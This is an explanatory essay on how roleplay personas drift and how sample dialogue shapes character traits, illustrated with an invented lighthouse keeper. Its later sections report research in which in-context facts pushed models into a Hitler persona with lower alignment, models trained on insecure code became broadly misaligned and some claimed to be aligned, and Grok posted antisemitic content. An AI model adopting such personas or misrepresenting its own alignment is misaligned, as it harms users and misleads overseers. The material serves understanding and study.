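The rating scale is a questionnaire that someone who knows the person normally fills out. Leins and colleagues used 18 of its items, each scored from 0 (not true at all) to 3 (completely true), so the total runs from 0 to 54. After every four messages, all four models rated the student from those messages alone, without seeing the persona prompt, and the researchers averaged their scores. That gave seven checkpoints per conversation, each based on two of the student's replies.

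The judges agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.90 for a single judge. But they were the same four models that played the students, so they may share a bias. No human rated the conversations.

### What the model receives

The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout every conversation. To correct the student, the software added a message in the user's role, beginning with "System:", and deleted it after the student's next reply. The friend never saw the message. The last column shows what Agnes would get.

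| Remedy | Added message | For Agnes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinjection | "As a reminder of your persona:" and the whole persona prompt | Her whole definition again |
| Reminder | Two fixed sentences asking the model to remember the persona in its system prompt and let the conversation reflect it | The same two sentences |
| Targeted instruction | Two to four new sentences about the behaviour that has slipped | "Your last two replies were a paragraph each, and one ended with an apology. Answer the next question in one sentence and mention the tide." |

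A monitor model, again DeepSeek, wrote the targeted instruction. It received the persona, the last four messages and a table showing the target score (the score at the first checkpoint), the current score and the difference for each of the 18 items. If the score for restlessness had fallen from 2.5 to 0.5, the monitor might tell the student to mention drumming on the desk during group work.

With fixed timing, the software sent a correction after the 8th, 16th and 24th messages. With triggered timing, it checked the total score after every fourth message from the 8th to the 24th, and sent a correction only if the score had risen or fallen by at least about 4.3 points since the first checkpoint. That threshold is about one standard deviation of the students' starting scores. The researchers tested reinjection and reminders with both kinds of timing, but targeted instructions only with triggered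 timing. The sixth condition had no corrections.

### Slower decline in every condition

Leins and colleagues fitted a line to the scores from the second checkpoint onwards, because no remedy could have an effect before then. The percentages compare that line's slope with the slope for students who got no remedy.

| Condition | First score | Last score | Points lost per checkpoint | Reduction in rate |
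|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | |
| Reminder, fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Reinjection, fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Reinjection, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Targeted instruction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

All five remedies slowed the drift, but none eliminated it. The percentages also leave out a steep early fall. Students with no remedy lost 19.9 points over the whole conversation. The fitted line accounts for 12 of those points, so roughly 8 had been lost by the second checkpoint. Students with targeted instructions lost 7.7 points over the whole conversation, or 61% less, which is probably closer than 87% to what somebody reading the entire chat would notice.

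The effect of a fixed correction wore off quickly. Scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between checkpoints when there was a reinjection in the interval, and fell by 5.2 when there was none. With reminders, scores fell by 0.6 points in intervals with a reminder and by 4.8 in those without. The intervals without a correction include the steep early fall, which exaggerates the contrast, but scores also rose and fell with the schedule later on. *Drift No More?*, from which the team adapted both remedies, found a similar pattern in simulated customer service. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced divergence from a reference model by up to 30%, but drift sometimes resumed afterward.

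Sending corrections more often might help. In a follow-up, the researchers sent five corrections instead of three, and the total fall shrank only from 16.0 to 14.4 points with reminders and from 13.1 to 12.8 with reinjection. But both schedules sent a correction just before the last checkpoint, which hides most of the benefit. At the sixth checkpoint, where only the more frequent schedule had just sent one, its scores were 3.4 points higher with reminders and 4.6 higher with reinjection. SillyTavern's post-history instructions go out with every request, so they would leave no gaps between corrections, but the researchers didn't test that.

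Triggered timing scored 0.11 points higher per checkpoint than the fixed schedule, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.29, so there was no evidence that it worked better overall. It also used more corrections. The typical conversation used all five opportunities with triggered reminders and four with triggered reinjection, compared with three on the fixed schedule. The threshold was evidently too low to be selective. A higher one would send fewer corrections, but a trigger fires only after the character has slipped.

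Reinjection did better than reminders by 0.28 points per checkpoint. Leins and colleagues call this tentative because the difference was not statistically significant for either student alone. But the estimates for the two students were nearly the same (0.30 and 0.27), so the lack of significance is probably due to the smaller samples. For the student with milder symptoms, reminders were not clearly better than doing nothing. If that holds for other characters, a reminder might be enough for a shouting pirate, but Agnes's dryness would need the full text.

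Reinjection here means adding a second copy of a persona that the model already has. Restoring a persona that is missing altogether works far better. In Fraile Navarro's experiments with the agent Paul, putting the lost persona back in the system prompt brought Paul back in all 10 sessions tested. When a user only contradicted the confused agent, it talked normally again in just 13 of 37. An author whose character suddenly forgets who it is should check that the finished request still contains the persona before writing reminders.

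### Why the 87% needs care

The monitor wrote its instructions from the same 18 items that the judges then used to score the student. If the score for interrupting had dropped, the monitor could tell the student to interrupt, and the judges would give points for it. The student might have become more like the intended person, or might only have worked through a list of symptoms. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not measure whether the conversations sounded natural or avoided stereotypes.

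The target is also questionable because it came from the student's first two replies, which may not have matched the persona prompt. If the mildly affected student started out far too scattered, the monitor would have maintained that exaggeration. Similarly, if Agnes opened by insulting her visitor in every sentence, it would keep her doing so.

The targeted remedy combined several things that the experiment did not test separately. The monitor used the recent conversation and scores showing which behaviours had changed and by how much, and it wrote new text each time. Any of these might account for most of the benefit. Perhaps two sentences about the current topic would work as well without any scores, in which case the remedy would need much less computation. The experiment also did not test targeted instructions on a fixed schedule.

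A fairer test would give one monitor the scores and another only the persona and the recent messages. People who had never seen the 18 items would then judge whether the student still seemed like the same person. I expect some of the advantage would remain, because an instruction about the next reply leaves less to interpretation than a general description, but the 87% is not a good estimate of how much.

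### Changing the questions instead

The friend's questions may matter as much as any correction. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had five models play similar students in conversations of nine exchanges. In one version, another model played the friend and asked whatever followed naturally. In the other, the friend followed a script that covered three situations (a lecture, group work and homework) in random order, each followed by "Can you help me understand that better?" and "What do you mean by that?" The script reduced drift by up to 97% without any reminders.

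The judges in that study rated three exchanges at a time, so with the script, every rating covered a new situation in which the student could lose a worksheet or stop listening. A student who has spent several messages on one detail of the homework has fewer chances to show 18 different symptoms, even if the persona is intact.

Part of the fall from 27.5 to 7.6 among the students with no remedy in the later experiment may therefore reflect a conversation that had narrowed. Narrowing can't explain all of it, since reinjection raised the scores without changing the friend's instructions. Either way, someone chatting with Agnes would do well to ask about the tide, the inspector or the night the lamp failed, since these questions give her something to be impatient about and require nothing extra.

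### What the remedies cost

Leins and colleagues did not measure token use, but their printed prompts allow a rough estimate. Suppose a chat has 100 user messages of 50 tokens each and 100 replies of 150 tokens each, and the student's persona adds about 220 tokens to each request. Without a remedy, the 100 requests total 1.02 million input tokens.

The fixed schedule sends a correction every four replies, or 24 times in this chat. The estimate for targeted instructions is 29 corrections, assuming the trigger fires at 60% of opportunities, as it did in the study's typical conversation.

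| Remedy | Extra input tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder, fixed | 650 | 0.06% |
| Reinjection, fixed | 5,500 | 0.5% |
| Reinjection, fixed, with every copy left in the history | 276,000 | 27% |
| Targeted instruction, triggered | 218,000 | 21% |

Reinjection adds little text to process if each copy is deleted after one reply. A copy that stays in the history is sent again with every later request, so 24 kept copies would be sent 1,200 times in total.

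Most of the tokens that targeted instructions use go to the ratings. Four judges reading about 900 tokens each at 49 checkpoints use 176,000 tokens, and the monitor uses another 39,000. Triggered reinjection would need the same ratings to decide when to send a 220-token persona, which is hard to justify when a fixed schedule works about as well. The judges and the monitor also write about 50,000 tokens, over three times as many as the student.

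At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, the reminders would cost about a quarter of a cent and reinjection about 2 cents. Targeted instructions would cost 87 cents, plus the cost of the text that the judges and the monitor write. The chat would cost $4.07 without caching. With caching it would cost around 30 cents, so targeted instructions could easily cost more than the conversation they correct. Using one judge instead of four, or a cheaper model, would make targeted instructions much cheaper. A SillyTavern user can also do the monitor's job by reading the last few replies and typing a specific instruction into the Author's Note.

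### Training the model instead

Developers can also train a model to stay in character, which changes its weights and adds nothing to the prompt. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a small Llama model that has 8 billion weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. "Multi-turn" means that the training covers whole conversations. The main score was

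C = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₜ) / t

where t is the number of replies and each J is 1 if a judge model finds that reply consistent with the persona prompt and 0 if not. The researchers trained the model separately for three roles.

| Role | Consistency before | Consistency after | Rise in consistency | Fall in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.981 | 58.5% | 95% |
| Student with a preferred way of learning | 0.824 | 0.994 | 20.6% | 97% |
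| Therapy patient | 0.657 | 0.904 | 37.6% | 72% |

The paper's headline claim is that training reduced inconsistency by over 55%. That figure seems to come from the 58.5% rise in consistency for the chat partner role. The last column shows the fall in inconsistency, calculated from the same scores. For every role, this fall is larger than the rise in consistency.

The trained patient still drifted, but less than the untrained one. Its consistency was 0.953 in conversations of 10 messages and 0.877 in those of 60, while the untrained patient's fell from 0.738 to 0.571. The untrained chat partner was more consistent in the long conversations (0.714) than in the short ones (0.488).

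As with the targeted instructions, the same kind of judgement both shaped the replies and scored them. The judge's decisions could also be odd. One patient, Alex, has severe imposter syndrome and attributes his successes to luck. When he said he felt that "one wrong move and everything will come crashing down", the judge marked the line inconsistent because fear of failure conflicts with self-doubt. Most readers would say the line suits Alex. However, Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings supported the improvement.

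For each role, generating and scoring the practice conversations took two to three days on two high-end graphics processors, and the reinforcement learning took about ten hours on three to five of them. That is far too much work for Agnes alone, but a company with millions of conversations would only have to do it once. The training also requires access to the model's weights, which users of Claude or Character.AI don't have. The researchers tested the trained model on existing personas, so it is unclear how well it would play a new character.

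Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained three larger open models on what real people had said in appeal court hearings, school board meetings and district council sessions. The models then held simulated meetings, and a classifier used only the words to guess who was speaking. The study measured drift as the change in the classifier's accuracy between the first and last tenth of a meeting. The absolute change averaged 0.128 for models that had only a prompt and 0.080 for the trained ones, and training reduced drift in 12 of 18 comparisons.

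The measure ignores the direction of change, and the trained speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because the training examples always included earlier dialogue, which a meeting lacks at the start. So some of the remaining 0.080 is improvement, which a roleplay author would welcome.

Training also changed which parts of the prompt helped. The full prompt included sample lines and stated rates, such as how often the speaker asks a question. For models trained on transcripts that labeled each remark's function, removing the sample lines raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.45 to 0.55, and removing the rates instead raised it to 0.61. A few sample lines may only interfere with what a model has already learned about a voice from thousands of real remarks.

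These results can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The 87% compares how fast symptom scores fell, the 58.5% compares average consistency over whole conversations, and the drop from 0.128 to 0.080 compares the size of a change in either direction. Suppose one version of Agnes is in character in 60% of her replies from start to finish, while another starts at 95% and ends at 85%. The first would do better on the measure from the simulated meetings because she doesn't drift, but the second would have higher average consistency because she is more often in character throughout.

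The starting points also differ, since a small model that is inconsistent in a third of its replies has more room to improve than GPT-5.5. The simulated meetings kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of conversation, so their history never grew long enough to crowd out the prompt. To find out whether training beats a 2-cent reinjection, someone would have to test both on the same model with the same characters and conversations.

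## Why examples produce traits nobody asked for

Sample lines do not show which of their features matter, so they can affect Agnes Tull in three ways that her author never intended.

| Effect | What the model picks up | How Agnes might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Words or formatting from the definition | She tells a man in a rowing boat to wipe his feet, or her reply ends with a stray bracket |
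| Style carry-over | A feature that the sample lines happen to share, such as length or mood | She is gloomy in every reply because all her sample lines were about storms |
| Inference | A wider personality that would explain the lines | She laughs when a visitor falls on the stairs |

An author can usually spot leakage and style carry-over by comparing a reply with the definition. An inferred personality is harder to trace, because Agnes can laugh at an injured visitor without repeating anything her author wrote.

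### Brackets, blushes and looping questions

Advice on leakage comes mostly from people who make character cards. The guides kingbri wrote in 2023 cover it in some detail and are good evidence that it happened, but they contain no counts, so it is hard to judge from them how often it did.

Both guides warn that several bracketed trait lists in one prompt make brackets more likely to appear in replies. Lorebooks are especially prone to this because each entry may be its own bracketed list, so a scene that activates five entries adds five lists. In *World Info Encyclopedia*, kingbri suggests deleting the brackets from every entry and adding two permanent entries, one containing only an opening bracket and the other only a closing one. Their order numbers place them before and after all the other entries, so the model receives one long list. This probably helps because every extra list is another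 example of brackets in the text.

A model can also mistake background for part of the scene. If the lorebook describes a harbour in plain prose, the model may continue the description as narration. kingbri places such text before the character's description, far from the reply, and advises against moving every entry towards the end of the prompt, where entries are more likely to leak into the reply.

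Style carry-over is harder to notice when reading the examples. According to kingbri, repeating an action such as blushing in the sample dialogue makes the character more likely to do it. The first version of Manami, the physics student from the same guide, used her name so often that the model started talking in the third person. On some models, a greeting that ends with a question makes the character ask one question after another, so Manami's greeting mentions that she is struggling with her course and stops before she asks for help.

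Authors can use the same tendency on purpose. In one of kingbri's recipes, the greeting opens with the character's private thought in angle brackets, and SillyTavern begins every later reply with the same opening words. The model then writes a thought each time. Agnes, for example, might think "Another one with no hat" before telling a visitor to shut the door. The thoughts recur partly because SillyTavern starts the phrase and the model only has to finish it.

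Zhu and colleagues provide firmer evidence that a character's manner carries over into later replies. They rewrote conversations and found that worse earlier replies led to worse later ones, but they measured overall quality rather than particular habits like blushing.

The remedy is to vary the features that don't matter. With only two sample lines, almost any feature they share could look deliberate. Agnes's author wants both of her lines to be short, but if both also take place at night in bad weather, nothing in them shows that the setting was incidental. A third short line about gulls on a calm morning would help more than an instruction to be less gloomy.

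### Ten facts about a dictator

Examples can change much more than style. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life. Each answer, written in the first person, gave a true detail that was harmless by itself, such as his birthplace, favourite music or a daily habit. The researchers put up to 32 of these question-and-answer pairs into a conversation with a model and then asked it something new. They did not train the model or tell it to play anyone.

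Five of the new questions were about identity, such as the speaker's name and his mother's name. Five others were unrelated to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The researchers asked each question 20 times, which gave 100 answers of each kind for each number of facts. GPT-4o mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the others from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly how acceptable they were by ordinary human values.

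Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time when the prompt contained about six facts, and nearly always when it contained 15. Its alignment on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53, although none of the facts expressed a political or moral opinion. The size of that fall is uncertain, because the researchers elsewhere report an alignment of only 20 to 30 for Llama with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment stayed at 70 to 80, so a model can adopt an identity without fully adopting the views that go with it.

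The unrelated questions may also exaggerate the change, since a question about ruling the world makes it easy for a dictator persona to answer in character. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74. Many of those questions, especially those about AI and society, gave the persona little to respond to.

Other personas produced very different results:

| Material in the prompt | Result |
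|---|---|
| The Terminator, in the year when the film character is a killer | GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time after one example, levelling off at 70% to 79%. Llama reached about 30% after 32 |
| US presidents | Llama gave president-related answers 40% to 60% of the time after 32 examples |
| German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names | Almost no change of persona after as many as 90 examples |

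GPT-4.1 was harder than Llama to turn into Hitler but easier to turn into the Terminator. A model's resistance evidently depends on the character, so an author who has tested one character on a model has learned little about how readily it will adopt another.

This experiment differs greatly from a character card because its facts, taken together, identify one famous person, and Agnes's lines don't identify anyone.

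*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) repeated the procedure on the same Llama model with ten historical people, such as Charles Darwin and Ada Lovelace, and five types of person, such as a Victorian spiritualist. A judge model also rated how well the answers to open questions stayed in character, from 0 for a generic assistant to 100.

| Facts in the prompt | Answers in the right identity | In-character rating |
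|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |
| None, but a persona prompt | 100% | 59.0 |

The averages combine famous characters, which reached 80% to 100%, with obscure ones, which stayed at 0%. Some of the zeros may come from the test itself, because a model cannot recover a name for a character who has none, such as the spiritualist. The last row matters more to an author, because a prompt that stated the character's identity, period, manner and knowledge had about twice the effect of 32 facts.

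Facts or lines alone therefore seem unlikely to produce an invented person. They might instead produce the nearest familiar type, and fiction has plenty of bitter old recluses for Agnes to resemble.

### Three sarcastic lines and a kind one

Suppose Agnes's author wants her to be kind underneath the dryness, and the model assigns probability to only two possible speakers, a kind woman with a dry wit and a woman who holds people in contempt. Based on Agnes's description, it assigns 0.7 to the kind woman and 0.3 to the contemptuous one. The author then adds three sarcastic lines. Either woman could say them, but the contemptuous one is twice as likely to say each line.

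Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after the lines = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each r is the probability that the contemptuous woman would say that line divided by the probability that the kind woman would. Here every r is 2. Odds convert back to a probability as odds / (1 + odds).

| Sample lines | Odds of contempt | Probability of contempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 | 0.30 |
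| One sarcastic line | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Two | 1.71 | 0.63 |
| Three | 3.43 | 0.77 |
| Three, and one kind line | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The kind line in the last row is eight times more likely to come from the kind woman, so it cancels all three sarcastic ones. On this account, the number of lines matters less than how well each one distinguishes the character from the people she could be mistaken for.

That is a useful question to ask of any sample line: who else would say this? Plenty of contemptuous people would say "Wipe your feet." Few would say this to someone who arrives soaked:

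> "You're wet. Blanket's by the stove. Don't drip on the charts."

It still sounds like Agnes. A kind line has to be kind in the character's own way. "You poor thing, do come in and get warm!" would also be evidence against contempt, but it would support a third possibility that the example left out, which is that Agnes is a gracious host. Assistant-trained models fall into that role easily.

The author can also change the starting odds by stating the trait. If "kind underneath, though she would deny it" lowers the probability of contempt to 0.05 before the model reaches any dialogue, the same three sarcastic lines raise it only to 0.30. This takes only a few words and seems the easiest protection, at least if the model gives the description the weight it deserves.

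The rule also explains how a trait could appear suddenly. If the probability of contempt starts at 0.01, perhaps because training has made the model less likely to play cruel people, three sarcastic lines raise it only to 0.07, but six raise it to 0.39 and eight to 0.72. Agnes's replies in the chat count as further lines, so an author who tests her for three messages might see nothing wrong.

These figures are based on the assumption that each line is independent evidence, but three similar jokes surely give the model less information than three unrelated ones.

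### How well the rule fits real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of the rule that allows for repetition. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each answered as a particular persona would. The personas included a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model then had to answer a new question from the same set.

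Their formula is

log odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ + am

N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial leaning, γ is the weight of an example, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. The last term covers steering, in which researchers add a direction to the model's activations with strength m, and a is how strongly the model responds. With α at 0 and no steering, the formula is the same as the calculation for Agnes.

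If α were 0.5, Agnes's three sarcastic lines would count as √3, or about 1.7, and the probability of contempt would rise to 0.59 instead of 0.77. (That value of α is invented for the illustration.)

Bigelow and colleagues used the formula to predict the model's answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the real answers. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the model adopt the persona. As in the Agnes calculation, the probability rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off. Berczi and colleagues report that the same kind of curve fits their Hitler results.

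A good fit does not show that the model works out who is speaking, because a formula with four adjustable numbers can match many S-shaped curves. Bigelow and colleagues also got similar results from a task without any persona, where the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. Bayes' rule may describe how models learn any pattern from examples, not just a persona.

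### Copying without a character

The rival explanation is that the model just continues the pattern. Language models have parts well suited to this, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes one of them, the induction head.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines an induction head as a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Researchers test for this by giving a model a random sequence followed by an exact repeat. A random sequence has no speaker, so a model that predicts the repeat correctly must be copying.

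Induction heads are an obvious possible cause of leakage. Once Agnes has started a sentence with "Wipe", they can copy the "your feet" that followed it earlier. Looser kinds of copying could also explain why style carries over. A model with three sarcastic answers in its prompt might produce a fourth without inferring anything about Agnes's personality.

Copying is a weaker explanation for the Hitler experiment. An answer about favourite music gives the model no dinner party guest list to copy, yet its answers to such questions changed anyway. Copying also should not depend on fame, but only the famous personas took hold in Sturgeon and colleagues' study. In Bigelow and colleagues' questionnaires, the persona answered "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the rest, so repeating the most common answer would not have worked.

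Another test by Sturgeon and colleagues gave more mixed results. They trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and scores how strongly the model represents a statement as true. They then compared the scores for two sets of statements that are false today. The historical person would have believed one set (for example, that an invisible aether carries light) and rejected the other. Adding 32 facts about that person to the prompt raised Llama's scores for the believed set by 0.88 relative to the rejected set.

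On Llama, random facts from the other people's lives produced a shift of 0.67, and neutral questions and answers about subjects like Antarctica produced 0.33. So about three quarters of the effect did not depend on the prompt describing one coherent person. A mix of facts from old biographies may be enough to suggest a historical period. On Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive shift. Sturgeon and colleagues write that these controls do not reproduce the effect, which is accurate for Qwen but too strong for Llama.

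The researchers acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Still, the result suggests that sample lines that don't portray a coherent character can push a model towards a general type.

An experiment on Agnes could separate the explanations better, because the model has never heard of her. It would start from the three sarcastic lines and change one thing at a time:

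| Change | If the model copies the pattern | If it infers a character |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what Agnes does when a visitor falls on the stairs | Little effect from the sarcastic lines, since none of them describes an accident | She is less likely to help |
| Add the line about the blanket and ask again | Little effect, unless she starts offering blankets | She is more likely to help |
| Keep her sarcastic lines, but have the visitor in each sample ask her to do her grumpy keeper act | She stays as sarcastic and unhelpful as before | Her sarcasm counts for much less, and she helps |

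The last change is the most informative because it keeps Agnes's words the same and changes only the reason for them. A model that copies in a subtler way, for instance by picking up a general pattern of negative responses, might still pass some of these tests, but copying would hardly explain why a visitor's request would cancel that pattern. Both mechanisms probably operate at once, with copying producing most of the wording and inference producing some of the conduct.

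### What sort of person would say that?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea of an inferred character into a general account of AI assistants. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict what a training example will do, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that input, and they expect training to make the assistant more like that character.

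Their account is mainly about training, but part of the evidence also covers prompts. They cite Chen and colleagues (2025) on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the activations produces the trait. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can all strengthen or weaken these vectors.

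This supports the idea that examples affect an internal trait, which then affects behaviour. The "evil" vector also breaks down into narrower features, including ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. If insulting lines raise the whole vector and not just the insult feature, a rude character could become manipulative without anyone asking for it. But according to Marks and colleagues, the prompt examples in that work displayed the trait itself. Finding out whether three merely sarcastic lines have the same effect would take a further measurement.

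Models trained to write insecure code can become hostile in unrelated conversations, a result known as emergent misalignment. The same training no longer has this effect when researchers change the user's message to ask for insecure code, which suggests a remedy. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

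Agnes's author could apply the principle by giving her sharpness a cause. In this exchange the visitor has earned it:

> A visitor says, "I climbed over the chain. Hope that's all right." Agnes says, "It was there for the drop. You're welcome."

Agnes would seem much nastier if she gave the same retort to someone who had politely asked the time. Asking her to act grumpy would excuse the sarcasm even more fully, but the model might then portray her as sweet when she isn't acting. No experiment seems to have tested this remedy on sample dialogue, so it is a reasonable guess based on results from training.

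The persona selection model is hard to prove wrong. Marks and colleagues treat human-like behaviour as support for it, and they attribute most strange mistakes to a model trying to portray a character but lacking the ability. In one of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 works out privately that 3 + 5 = 8, tells the user that this is incorrect, and then reverses itself. They may be right that this is a botched portrayal, but the same explanation could fit almost any behaviour. They say they are unsure how complete the account is. For a roleplay author, the account is useful because it suggests a good question to ask about each line.

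### When the examples are training data

Berczi and colleagues argue that examples in a prompt and the same examples in training act on the same underlying belief about who is speaking. But their results show some important differences between the two, so prompting with examples is not just a weaker form of training on them.

In the clearest case, described by Marks and colleagues, a model trained on old-fashioned bird names wrote as though it were living in the 19th century and stated that the United States had 38 states. But putting ninety bird names in a prompt had almost no effect. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment also reported that they could not reproduce it with examples in a prompt. The Hitler facts show that a prompt can produce a broad change of character, but this seems to require a character the model already knows well.

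Training is also harder to undo. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 Hitler facts and then filled its prompt with answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Those answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. In the less heavily trained versions, the first four to eight assistant answers made the Hitler identity more common. The researchers suspect that the question-and-answer format matched the training data, so the model responded to the format before the content had much effect.

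Sturgeon and colleagues found that persona prompts and biographical facts changed what the models said but barely changed which statements the truth probe classified as true. A model with emergent misalignment changed much more deeply. When challenged, it stood by its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for a model trained on ordinary roleplay answers. The roleplay model often withdrew a claim while staying in character, for example as Darwin.

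Training sometimes leads models to name the character they have become. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes this in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

 

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined OpenAI's o3-mini after training that rewarded it for giving incorrect advice. The model's written reasoning mentioned "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" and other alternatives to ChatGPT substantially more often than it did after training that rewarded correct advice. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but the inference account would predict that a model mentions another persona before misbehaving.

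A trained model's behavior also doesn't always match how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of narrowly bad material, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. A single coherent villainous persona would explain the first group well. The second group looks more like the result of a villainous persona that lies about itself, or of bad habits with no such persona behind them, and these two possibilities are difficult to tell apart from outside.

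Unwanted traits are easier to fix for authors who work only with prompts. If a sample line gives Agnes a trait she shouldn't have, deleting the line removes its direct effect, though replies already in the chat will still serve as examples.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

An instruction can turn other people's text into examples. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, replies to users' posts. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. A few days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

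xAI's own explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced, blames three other lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that an update had brought back a set of deprecated instructions by mistake, and that the update was live for 16 hours.

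The line about tone is the one most like sample dialogue. Agnes's author chooses her sample dialogue and can reread it, but the line about tone turned every post Grok answered into a style sample that nobody at xAI had chosen. A hateful post called for a hateful tone, and on the inference account, someone who speaks in that tone probably holds the opinions that go with it. The line about giving offence would have made such a speaker more plausible from the start.

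xAI says that it found the three lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stops. That is the right method, but the diagnosis is the company's own, and a few lines of text are a more comfortable culprit than a model's training. Czopek concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a role as well. The same lines might have done much less harm in a model with different training, just as the same Hitler facts lowered GPT-4.1's alignment far less than Llama's.

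An author can use ablation to find which sample line causes an unwanted trait. If Agnes keeps laughing at injured visitors, the author can remove one line, generate 20 replies to the same message, count the laughs, then put the line back and try the next. If the count drops sharply without a particular line, that line is causing the laughter. If no single line makes much difference, several may be acting together. In the Bayes' rule example, deleting one of the three sarcastic lines lowers the probability of contempt only from 0.77 to 0.63, while adding the blanket by the stove lowers it to 0.30.
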